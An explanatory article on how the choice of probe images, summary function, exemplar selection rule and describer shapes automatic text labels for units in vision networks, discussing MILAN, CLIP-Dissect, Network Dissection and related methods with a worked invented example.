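# How the choice of images shapes automatic descriptions of vision neurons

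## How the choice of images enters a unit's label

A vision network is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the object pictured. It consists of a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the numbers in the layer below. These numbers get their meaning from training on many example images, not from a programmer, so it is usually unclear what any particular one represents. Since 2017 researchers have built automatic methods that attach a short description, such as "stripes", to each one, so that a person can get some idea of what a network has learned without studying thousands of parts by hand.

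Most of these methods find images that produce a high output from one unit of the network, then pass them to a captioning program, which describes what they seem to have in common. Someone has to choose which images to pass on, and that choice can change the description.

### From a network to a label

A *unit* is the part of the network that the description is about. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a unit is usually a channel, which is one filter and the grid of numbers it produces, one per image position. Many papers, including *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), call a channel a "neuron". A unit's *activation* is the number or grid it produces for an image, and the grid is called an *activation map*.

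Some units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, that responds most to birds and to poles. In less drastic cases, a unit has a *secondary behaviour*, which is a response, often weaker, to another kind of image that the main label leaves out.

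Researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), partly to avoid the problem of polysemantic units. The SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active components. Each component corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, called an SAE feature, and can be treated as a unit. Much of the recent evidence on image selection comes from SAE features and may not apply to ordinary neurons, whose responses tend to be more mixed.

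The usual procedure for labelling a unit has five steps:

1. Run a collection of images, the *probe dataset*, through the network and record the unit's activation map for each image.
2. Reduce each map to a single number with a *summary function*, usually the mean or the maximum over all positions.
3. Rank the images by that number.
4. Select a handful of them, the *exemplars*.
5. Show the exemplars to a *describer* and keep its words as the *label*.

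The describer can be a person, a captioning model, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, and it may be given very little information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) prints a prompt for a vision-language model. The prompt contains a three-by-three grid of the images that most activate an SAE feature, with their activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, and ends with the unfinished sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the sample answer, the model completes it with "white and brown dogs". The wording implies that the neuron does one main thing, which gives a describer some reason to leave out a secondary behaviour even when one of the nine images shows it.

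In symbols, the label *L* of a unit *u* is

*L* = *D*( *S*( { (*x*, *g*(*A*ᵤ(*x*))) : *x* in *P* } ) )

where *A*ᵤ(*x*) is the unit's activation map for image *x*, *P* is the probe dataset, *g* the summary function, *S* the selection rule and *D* the describer. The network enters this expression only through *A*ᵤ. Replace any of the other four and *L* can change while every weight in the network stays as it was. Two labels for one unit can therefore disagree without either describer having made a mistake.

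An older family of methods uses no describer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept in a fixed list. For each unit, the method finds the cutoff that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, across all positions in all images. In each image, the positions above the cutoff, scaled up to the image's size, form a mask. The method then compares this mask with the human-made mask for each concept by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. A unit counts as a dog detector if its IoU with "dog" exceeds the paper's threshold of 0.04.

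The label also depends on how far down from a unit's strongest responses one goes before naming it. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), tested this by varying the 0.5% cutoff. A looser cutoff matched units with general concepts such as colours and textures, and a tighter one produced fewer matches with objects. This result concerns matching units to annotated concepts, not captioning, but the choice is much the same as in step 4.

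### Ranking by mean or by maximum

Step 2 determines which images count as "strongest", though papers often describe it in only half a sentence. For example, on a map of 7 by 7 positions, one image might contain a small spot that activates a single position at 10 and leaves the other 48 at zero, while another image activates every position at 1. The image with the spot ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the uniform image ranks higher by mean, because 10 divided by 49 is only about 0.2 and the uniform image still scores 1.

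*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) formally defines both the maximum rule and the mean rule, but uses a sum in place of the mean, which gives the same ranking for maps of equal size. It notes that the two rules generally select different top images. Summing favours images in which the pattern appears in many places, while the maximum favours images with a small, strongly activating region. The paper also cites an earlier observation that sums work better for low-level patterns and maxima for high-level ones. If a unit can output negative values, an image with both strong positive and strong negative regions can have a low sum.

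Neither the mean nor the maximum keeps all the information in the map. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, point out that one high value can produce the same mean as many low ones, and that small but intense spots can distort a ranking by maximum. They suggest recording the standard deviation alongside the mean to distinguish one high value from many low ones.

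There is no settled convention for choosing between the maximum and the mean. *Summit* (2019), a tool for visualising what networks respond to, takes the maximum on the grounds that a mean may dampen relevant channels. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean by default and switch to the maximum for a comparison with human annotations. Two groups can therefore show their describers quite different images, even though both report that they labelled a unit from its top images.

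Ranking images by a unit's maximum activation also creates a practical problem. If an image ranks highly because of one small region, a describer given the whole image may describe something else in it. In the paper on Concept Relevance Propagation, one filter's top images include a bird with a striking red spot on its head, but the filter was responding to stripes on the bird's breast. The researchers admit in a footnote that the images had distracted them too. One remedy is to crop or mask each exemplar to the region where the unit is active.

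### Rules for selecting exemplars

Once the unit's activation is known for every image, the simplest rule is *top-k selection*, which keeps the *k* images with the highest activation. Hernandez and colleagues define a unit's exemplar set as all inputs whose activation exceeds a threshold. That set is too large to use, so their system MILAN approximates it with the fifteen highest-activating images.

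*Quantile sampling* draws exemplars from stated parts of the ranked list. Its equal-count form divides the list into groups of equal size, such as tenths, and takes the same number of images from each. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, use a variant that keeps only the images on which a feature counts as active, then draws at random between a lower and an upper quantile of those. The lower quantile that gave the best labels depended on the dataset. Raising it makes the method more like top-*k*. Oikarinen and Weng similarly drew images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a unit's ranking to inspect labels they already had.

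*Equal-width bins* divide the activation scale instead of the list. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied SAE features in an early image classifier by splitting the range from zero to each feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampling images at random from each. Gorton's stated reason was to avoid an "interpretability illusion", in which the top examples suggest a clear meaning that does not fit the feature's weaker activations.

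Equal-count and equal-width spacing select different points because activations are very unevenly spread. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) tried both when choosing 32 points along an activation dimension to visualise. Most activations are zero or close to it, so equal-count spacing clustered the points near zero, and equal-width spacing gave more informative pictures. The researchers judged this by eye because they had no metric for it, but the clustering follows from arithmetic and would occur for any unit that is inactive on most images.

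The rules so far pick images that are meant to show what a unit responds to. One can also add *contrast images*, low-activating pictures that show the describer what the unit does not respond to. These help because things that often appear together in the world also appear together in a unit's top images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit for cartons that is labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. A describer that sees only cats in boxes cannot determine which of the two the unit responds to.

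*Random negatives* are contrast images drawn at random from the low-activating part of the probe dataset. *Matched negatives* resemble the exemplars. For each exemplar *x*⁺, Bouanani and colleagues pick

*x*⁻ = the image *x* in *P* that maximises ⟨φ(*x*⁺), φ(*x*)⟩, subject to *a*(*x*) < μ

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation after averaging over positions, μ is the mean of *a* over the probe dataset, and φ turns an image into a list of numbers such that similar images have a large inner product ⟨ , ⟩. In words: the most similar image on which the unit is less active than average. For the carton unit that might be a cat on a sofa. They then show a vision-language model both grids and ask for what is present in one and absent from the other. The function φ comes from a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, so with matched negatives a third model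 has a hand in the label, besides the network under study and the describer.

There is decent evidence that low-activating images carry information the top ones lack. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about an SAE feature. They then showed it two new, similar-looking photographs and had it pick the one that activates the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On a set of bird photographs, with features from the vision model DINOv3, accuracy was 66.3% when the model saw top images and 73.0% when it also saw low-activating ones. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and vision model tested, though by only about two percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These figures measure what the images convey when the model sees them directly. It is less clear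 whether a written description would keep the gain, since a description based on the top images reached only 62.8% on the same birds, compared with 66.3% for the images themselves.

### An invented unit that likes accordions

In a made-up example with invented numbers, a unit is tested on a probe dataset of 50,000 photographs. Two hundred show accordions and produce activations of 8 to 10. Another 1,500 show radiator grilles and produce activations of 4 to 6. The other 48,300 produce activations below 2.

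Top-*k* selection with *k* = 15 takes 0.03% of the images, and all fifteen are accordions. The label will be "accordions", and even a better describer could not make it broader, because the first grille is ranked 201st.

Suppose the researcher instead draws fifteen images at random from the 1,700 that produce a clear response. On average, the sample contains about 13 grilles and 2 accordions. A sensible describer would write "radiator grilles" and treat the accordions as noise. About 15% of such samples contain no accordions, so the label also depends on chance.

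Equal-count sampling over those same 1,700 images barely changes the balance. Each tenth holds 170 images. The top tenth is all accordions, the next has 30 accordions and 140 grilles, and the other eight are all grilles, so drawing one image from each tenth yields one accordion or occasionally two. The rule does much worse on the whole dataset. Nine of the ten groups then contain no images that activate the unit above 2, and about two thirds of the images in the top group don't either.

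With ten equal-width bins between 0 and 10, accordions fill two bins, grilles fill two, weak responses fill the lowest two, and four are empty. Drawing equally from the occupied bins shows the describer as many accordions as grilles, plus some images that barely activate the unit. The describer might write "accordions and radiator grilles". It might instead write "rows of parallel ridges", because the folds of a bellows look rather like the slats of a grille, and the unit would then seem to have one broad preference rather than two unrelated ones. With top-*k* selection, the describer would not see both kinds together, so it could not compare them. However, equal draws hide how common each kind is. In this dataset, grilles outnumber accordions by more than seven to one.

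If we remove the 200 accordions from the probe dataset and use top-*k* again, the highest activation is 6, the top fifteen images are all grilles, and the label is "grilles". Nobody could tell from the ranked list that anything is missing. Bau and colleagues warned of the same limit in their own method, which cannot give a unit a good score for a concept that Broden lacks. Oikarinen and Weng think methods based on captioning are unlikely to name something absent from the images they caption.

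With accordions as the exemplars again, the describer can also be shown contrast images. Random negatives might be a beach, a bus and a plate of noodles. These differ from an accordion in nearly every respect, so they rule out very little and the label stays "accordions". Matched negatives could well be pianos, which share the keys, the seated player and perhaps the stage. A describer asked what the accordions have that the pianos lack has good reason to answer "bellows". That label is narrower and probably describes the strongest responses better, but it doesn't account for the grilles. No grille is among the exemplars, and none can qualify as a matched negative, because grilles activate the unit at 4 or more and its mean activation in this example cannot be much above 2.

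Real units seldom divide so cleanly, but research on language models has found similar trade-offs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) labelled SAE features from snippets of text. Labels based on the top examples were often concise and specific but failed to cover the rest of the feature's activity. Labels based on random samples covered more but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Sampling from each tenth of the activation distribution could produce labels too broad to mean much. Wider sampling doesn't guarantee a better label, because a describer that has to find one phrase for a very mixed set of examples may give a vague one.

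It seems best to match the selection rule to the question. The top fifteen images can show what drives a unit hardest. Random draws from the responding images are better for showing a typical response, and equal-width bins are better for finding out whether the unit responds to something else at half strength. Matched negatives help with the narrower question of which detail in a familiar picture the unit depends on. "Accordions", "radiator grilles" and "bellows" are all defensible labels for the invented unit, and a reader who sees only one of them, without the selection rule and the probe dataset, cannot tell which of these questions it answers.

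## Labels from the fifteen strongest images in MILAN

The invented accordion unit was labeled "accordions" because its describer received only the fifteen top-ranked images. Real units have been labeled this way since 2022, when *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN. Unlike Network Dissection, MILAN generates its own phrases, such as "grass around animals" for a unit that responds to grass only when an animal is nearby. Later systems use far stronger captioning models, but many still start from a short list of top-ranked images.

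### From every active region to fifteen images

Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplar set of unit *i* as

*E*ᵢ = { *x* in *X* : *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *η*ᵢ }

where *X* contains every possible image patch of the size the unit can see, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the unit's activation on patch *x*, and *η*ᵢ is a threshold. MILAN's fifteen images stand in for this set, which is far too large to list. The threshold, which 1% of the unit's activations exceed, then serves only to mask each image, so that the describer works mainly from the regions where the unit is strongly active.

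The fifteen images leave out most of the activations above the threshold, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a unit has a 7 by 7 activation map and the probe dataset has 50,000 images. That makes 2.45 million activations, of which 1%, or 24,500, exceed the threshold. Each image has only 49 positions, so these activations must come from at least 500 images. The fifteen images the describer sees contain at most 735 of them, or 3%.

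Keeping only the fifteen strongest images would remove the radiator grilles from the accordion unit's exemplars. The unit's 200 accordion photographs contain at most 9,800 positions, so at least 14,700 of the positions above the threshold must come from other photographs. The grilles rank next by maximum response, so the full exemplar set would include some of them. Even the full set excludes responses below the threshold. The describer also receives no activation values, so its description cannot reflect whether the fifteenth image activates the unit almost as strongly as the first or only half as strongly.

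Hernandez and colleagues knew that the top regions don't fully characterise a unit. They used them anyway because earlier researchers had got practical results from such regions alone, for instance finding units that trigger a particular class prediction, or ways to fool a classifier. In their impact statement, they call MILAN's labels partial and potentially noisy. They also call the fifteen images "representative inputs", which seems too generous for images picked because they are extreme. They report no comparison with a different number of images, or with images from further down the ranking.

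### Annotations written from the same images

MILAN's describer is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units. Hernandez and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write these descriptions. Each worker saw the fifteen top images for one unit, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence about them. This took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08. Three workers described each of 20,272 units from seven networks. The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, contains about 60,000 sentences.

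Workers were told to summarise everything in the highlighted regions and warned that the regions might show several different things. They could therefore mention a secondary behaviour, but only if it appeared among the fifteen images, and they never saw an image that left the unit inactive. By contrast, Gu and colleagues (2026), in their fullest prompt, pair each top image with a low-activating one and ask which visual property distinguishes them.

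MILAN's captioning model learned to describe a unit's strongest images, because every training example pairs those images with a sentence about them. This makes it hard to use MILAN to test other ways of selecting images. Fifteen images from the middle of a unit's ranking would be unlike the sets the model was trained on, and a poor label might only reflect that mismatch.

MILAN's describer sometimes omits things that appear in the images it receives. One unit responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and its top images include both, but the label leaves out the cupcakes. Sampling a wider range of images would not fix this kind of error.

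Human descriptions also tend to be generic. Workers wrote "text" for a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that responds specifically to text on screens. To counter this, MILAN lowers the score of phrases that people would be likely to write regardless of the unit. This correction brought its labels closer to the human ones in all four networks where Hernandez and colleagues tested it, though the gain was tiny in one. Even so, MILAN's labels for units outside its training data averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions, and used about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600.

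### Transfer to other networks and datasets

The seven annotated networks use four designs. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are convolutional classifiers, and BigGAN is an image generator. Each of these three appears in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The seventh network, DINO, was trained only on ImageNet. It is a vision transformer, which does not slide filters across the image as convolutional networks do. The paper does not state which images went through each network. They presumably came from the network's training collection or, for BigGAN, from the generator itself, since it doesn't take photographs as input.

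Hernandez and colleagues tested whether MILAN works on unfamiliar networks by training it on some of the annotated units and comparing its labels for the others with the human descriptions. They made the comparison with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Trained on units from | Tested on units from | BERTScore |
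|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

When the training and test units came from the same network, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Moving to a new network therefore lowered scores substantially for BigGAN, which had scored about 0.5 on its own units, but little or not at all for ResNet-152. Typical mistakes on unfamiliar material included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes", using generic phrases like "similar color patterns", and describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

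The two rows on datasets do not isolate the effect of the probe dataset. A Places365 network differs from an ImageNet network in its weights and presumably also in the images used to probe it, so either difference could explain a lower score. All the tests measure how well MILAN imitates people who saw the same fifteen top images. A label that misses half of what a unit does can therefore still score well if the human descriptions miss the same half. Hernandez and colleagues present these results as a sanity check on the captioning model, not as evidence that the labels are reliable.

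The human descriptions are a weak standard. Agreement between workers who described the same unit averaged between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. MILAN's agreement with the workers was higher, at 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks left out of its training. The paper doesn't make clear whether the two figures were computed in the same way. If they were, MILAN's descriptions were closer on average to the workers' descriptions than those were to each other. That could happen if MILAN tends to produce safe, generic phrases.

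### What the labels were used for

Hernandez and colleagues argue that labels should be judged by whether people can do something useful with them. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct name printed in the corner of half the pictures. When they tested it on pictures with a randomly chosen name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the labels raised it by less than one point. Top images seem good enough for this purpose, because deleting a unit that responds most strongly to text weakens the network's response to text, even if the unit also responds less strongly to other things.

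Top-*k* selection is riskier for measuring how many things a unit responds to. In another experiment, units whose labels contained very dissimilar words mattered less to a classifier's accuracy than randomly chosen units. But if the second kind of image a unit responds to first appears at rank sixteen, the unit would have a coherent label, and this analysis would count it as responding to only one thing.

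The choice of probe images matters most in an audit of networks trained on blurred faces. Other researchers had blurred every face in ImageNet to protect privacy and trained 12 classifiers on the result. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether these networks still had units that respond to faces. Using only unblurred exemplars, they labelled a subset of units in each network and the same units in ordinary versions trained on unblurred images. They inspected by hand every unit whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". The ordinary networks had 213 face units in total, and the networks trained on blurred images had 142.

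Unblurred exemplars were the right choice for the main conclusion, which is that blurring the training images does not stop a network from developing units that respond to clear faces. With blurred exemplars, no clear face could have appeared among the top images, so the audit could not have found such a unit. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because some units in the blurred networks may respond most strongly to a blurred oval above a pair of shoulders. If only unblurred images are ranked, the top images for such a unit might show hats or hair, and the unit would then not be counted. The fall of one third therefore applies to units that respond to clear faces, and may overstate the fall in units that detect people's heads. Probing each network with both blurred and unblurred versions of the same photographs would show how the two falls differ.

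The audit also found units in the blurred networks that seemed to prefer female faces or Asian faces. Top-*k* selection itself cannot show how strong such a preference is. If all fifteen images show women, then women's faces produce the unit's highest activations, but men's faces might produce activations only slightly lower and be left out of the set. Hernandez and colleagues say that the preference is not exclusive. Measuring its strength would require the unit's activations on a broad sample of faces.

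### The same word for every unit

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) introduced a labelling method called Describe-and-Dissect and tried to use MILANNOTATIONS as an answer key for testing labelling methods. They randomly chose 103 units from the ImageNet version of ResNet-152, considering only units where at least two of the three human descriptions were fairly similar. They used CLIP to turn each label and each human description into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. For a fair comparison, they used a version of MILAN trained on Places365 units.

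MILAN scored 0.770 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.777. Giving every unit the label "depictions" scored 0.786, almost as high as the similarity between the human descriptions themselves (0.788). "Depictions" also came first overall on two other measures of similarity, although Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher in the deepest of the four layers on two of the three measures. Bai and colleagues concluded that the annotations are too noisy to rank labelling methods. That seems right, because a score that is highest for a word with no information about any particular unit can't be used to identify informative labels. For the same reason, MILAN's lower score is not evidence that its labels are useless.

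The result also provides very little evidence about top-*k* selection. The three workers who described a unit all saw the same fifteen images, so their disagreement must come from how people interpret and word what they see. Bai and colleagues did not vary the number of images or take any from lower in the ranking. More varied images might well have made the workers disagree more. The 103 units were also the easier ones, since people had partly agreed on them.

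A more relevant test checks labels against images outside the top fifteen. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. They estimated whether each unit's label applied to every image in a standard ImageNet test collection, then correlated those estimates with the unit's activations. A perfect label would score 1 and an irrelevant one about 0. MILAN's labels averaged 0.092 on a late layer of ResNet-50 and 0.019 on a late layer of a vision transformer. The best method that assigns one concept per unit, which was fitted to the whole range of activations, scored 0.241 and 0.297.

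Oikarinen and colleagues also explain why earlier evaluations had missed the problem. Those studies usually showed people a unit's top images and asked whether the label fit them. This measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the label covers. "Depictions" would get a perfect score because every photograph is a depiction. Correlation over all images is lower for such a label because it also fits the images that leave the unit inactive.

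MILAN's fifteen images can't fully explain its low scores, because Describe-and-Dissect also works from top images and scored 0.153 and 0.105 in the same test. MILAN was also poorly suited to the vision transformer, whose units gave one number per image. Oikarinen and colleagues had to fill a whole activation map with that number, so the mask could no longer pick out a region. They suspect that newer describers that look only at top images write labels too specific to fit a unit's weaker responses, and that this might matter less for SAE features, which tend to respond to one kind of thing. MILAN's labels are often too vague instead. Both faults lower the correlation, so the score alone does not show which is responsible.

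## What one unit responds to below its maximum

MILAN's labels describe the fifteen images that activate a unit most strongly. In an appendix to *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng checked how much further a label holds by keeping it and looking at lower-ranked images.

### Old labels on weaker images

CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with one of 20,000 common English words instead of writing a caption. It uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each probe image, then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. In practice it uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng had mostly judged the labels against the top five or ten images, which they acknowledge gives an incomplete picture. For the appendix, they took the units that CLIP-Dissect could label best in two networks, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. They then drew random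 images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images ranked by each unit's activation.

The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images from the two wider bands showed something only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fitted these bands better than object labels did. Oikarinen and Weng judged the fit by eye and give no counts. They looked only at units with unusually clear labels, so a typical unit's label might fit the wider bands less well.

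Their explanation is that the probe dataset has few images of any one high-level concept. This is true of ImageNet's validation set, a common probe dataset, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Even if a unit responds to only one class, that class can fill only the top 0.1% of the unit's ranked images. The top 1% contains 500 images, so at least 450 of them must show something else. A low-level concept such as green, by contrast, appears in thousands of images.

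On this explanation, which images rank lower depends as much on the dataset as on the unit. If the dataset has few violins, a violin detector may rank cellos next, and adding more violins would push the cellos down. But Oikarinen and Weng also suggest, among their limitations, that some units do different things at different levels of activation. Their check can't separate the two possibilities because it only tests whether the old label still fits. The weaker activations would have to be labeled separately to find out whether they have a meaning of their own.

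### A separate label for each range

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) gave each unit five labels, one for each range of its activation. Their method uses annotated concepts, not captions. It builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, in which Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by replacing the single best concept with a logical formula, such as "water AND NOT blue" (an invented example).

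The method works as follows:

1. Run an annotated dataset through the network and collect the unit's non-zero activations at every image position.
2. Sort these activations into five groups with K-Means, a standard algorithm that puts each number in the group whose average is closest. The smallest and largest values in a group define a range, from τ₁ to τ₂.
3. For each range, search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, that has the highest IoU with the positions in that range.
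4. Compare the five formulas.

The IoU of a formula *F* for one range is

IoU(*F*, τ₁, τ₂) = Σₓ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*x*, *F*)| / Σₓ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*x*, *F*)|

where *M*(*x*) is the set of positions in image *x* at which the activation lies between τ₁ and τ₂, *S*(*x*, *F*) is the set of positions whose annotations satisfy the formula, and both sums run over the whole dataset. If 100 positions fall in the range, 300 satisfy the formula and 60 do both, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. Network Dissection is the special case with one concept and one range, from the top-0.5% cutoff upwards.

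La Rosa and colleagues chose K-Means over fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for a single concept, such as "car". That concept might then be chosen as the label on both sides of the boundary or on neither. They settled on five groups after trying ten and fifteen, which mostly repeated the same labels. The search in step 3 would normally take over an hour per range. They cut this to under two minutes by first computing an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU and skipping any formula whose estimate was too low for it to be chosen.

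Most of their results come from the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and probed with ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They also tested a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative.

| Range | Average IoU, ResNet-18 | Default labels, ResNet-18 | Default labels, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
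| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The formulas for the lowest activations score highest on IoU, but they were formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations mean nothing, and got such formulas in every range. They therefore call these formulas *default labels*, and call a range *unspecialized* if its whole formula is a default label. The last two columns of the table give the share of unspecialized ranges among 128 randomly chosen units.

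The lowest range probably has a high IoU because it covers many pixels. Suppose a range covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated formula covers half of all pixels. By chance they share a sixth and together cover two thirds, so the IoU is 0.25. If the range covers only 0.5% of the pixels, chance gives an IoU of about 0.005. An IoU of 0.09 in a small range can therefore be much better evidence that the formula and the range are related than 0.27 in a large one.

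### Streets, windmills and closets

In ResNet-18, labels tended to become more specific as activation rose, from general concepts such as "building" or "sky" to particular objects. La Rosa and colleagues call this *progressive specialization*. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in every activation range, but the settings become more specific in higher ranges. A top-*k* label for this unit would be too narrow, though not badly wrong.

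Unit 368 is a real unit that behaves like the invented accordion unit. Across its activation ranges, it responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks, and a label based only on its strongest responses would leave some of these out.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand to see how common this is. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of units were polysemantic when they looked only at the highest activations. Over all five ranges the figure was about 85%, and the other 15% or so had related labels throughout. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. Part of the rise is also to be expected, because a unit now has five chances to show an unrelated concept instead of one. If each range independently had a 31% chance, 84% of units would be polysemantic in at least one. The ranges are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the 85% figure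 is not evidence that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. The figure also depends on how one treats default labels, since "black OR blue OR grey" could make almost any unit count as polysemantic. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), does not count them towards polysemanticity.

The results are also harder to interpret because the method sorts positions within images rather than whole images. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weaker activations often surround the object that the strongest ones cover. In a photograph of a street, the centre can therefore fall in the highest range and the edges, with buildings and sky, in the lower ones. Some of the intermediate values may not come from the network. The method enlarges each activation map to the size of the annotations, for instance by interpolation, which adds intermediate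 values between a strong position and a weak neighbour. Progressive specialization could therefore partly reflect the blurred margins of a single response. This explanation works less well for unit 368, because closets do not usually appear near windmills.

For the same reason, the five labels don't show what a captioning model would write given images from five parts of a ranking. A whole-image ranking would put the street photograph near the top, so its edges would never appear as an example of weak activation. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that captioning methods could start from their ranges, but they did not try this. A follow-up, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), compares the original method with one that isn't tied to a fixed list of concepts, but its side-by-side pictures for twenty units all come from the highest range.

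### How much the strongest images matter to the network

Different labels at lower activations would matter little if the network made no use of those activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50 by setting one channel at a time to zero and checking how the network's predictions changed on ImageNet's validation images. They define the impact of a unit on image *x* as

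*I*(*x*) = (ΔAcc(*x*) − ΔLoss(*x*)) / 2

ΔAcc(*x*) is 1/*N* if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1/*N* if it does so only without the unit, and 0 otherwise, where *N* is the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. ΔLoss(*x*) is the change in the network's loss on the image when the unit is removed, as a fraction of its total loss. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the right class. A positive impact means the unit helps.

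They then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and added up the absolute values of the impacts, starting with the highest-ranked image. The table shows the share of a unit's total impact that comes from the images that activate it most, averaged over units.

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
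| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The fifteen images MILAN uses to describe a unit account for about a quarter of one percent of the unit's effect, and the hundred images behind a CLIP-Dissect label account for 1.5%. Even the top tenth of the ranking accounts for less than a third. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a unit's impact is spread "quite evenly" over all inputs, which fits the first layer better than the last. Averaged over all units, each of the top fifteen images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, though fifteen are too few to make up much of the total, and the weaker half of the ranking contributes only 22.5%.

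There are two reasons to think the measure overstates the role of weak activations. First, it ignores signs, so small random effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and tens of thousands of weakly activating images contribute to the total. Second, setting an activation to zero can disturb the network even where the activation carries no information about the picture. If a unit outputs about 0.4 on most photographs, for example, later layers have adapted to that value. Replacing the activation with the unit's average would avoid much of this disturbance. Oikarinen and Weng use the average as a baseline elsewhere in the paper, but not here. A better baseline could considerably change the figures for the top 10% and 50%, but it seems unlikely to raise the share of fifteen images from 0.26% to anything like a majority.

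### Snow at the top, dogs further down

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a *linear explanation*. For example, "2 × dog + 1 × pet" predicts the unit's activation on any image from the probabilities that the image shows a dog and that it shows a pet. These probabilities come either from the dataset's class names or from SigLIP, the image-and-text model later used to test MILAN's labels. They use a regression on 70% of the probe images to find promising concepts, then add these one at a time, up to ten, and stop when none improves the fit enough on another 10%. Like La Rosa and colleagues' method, this one doesn't generate captions. All images count in the fit, including those that barely activate the unit.

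Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation scale of unit 136, in the last group of layers, into eight equal-width bins and plotted which classes appeared in each. The high bins contain scenes of snow and skiing, and the largest weights in the unit's explanation are for "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". The lower bins contain many dog-like animals, which the older methods missed. The paper describes these as two distinct roles, but they may be less separate, since dogs pull sleds and huskies are often photographed in snow. Unit 140 responds to birds across its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

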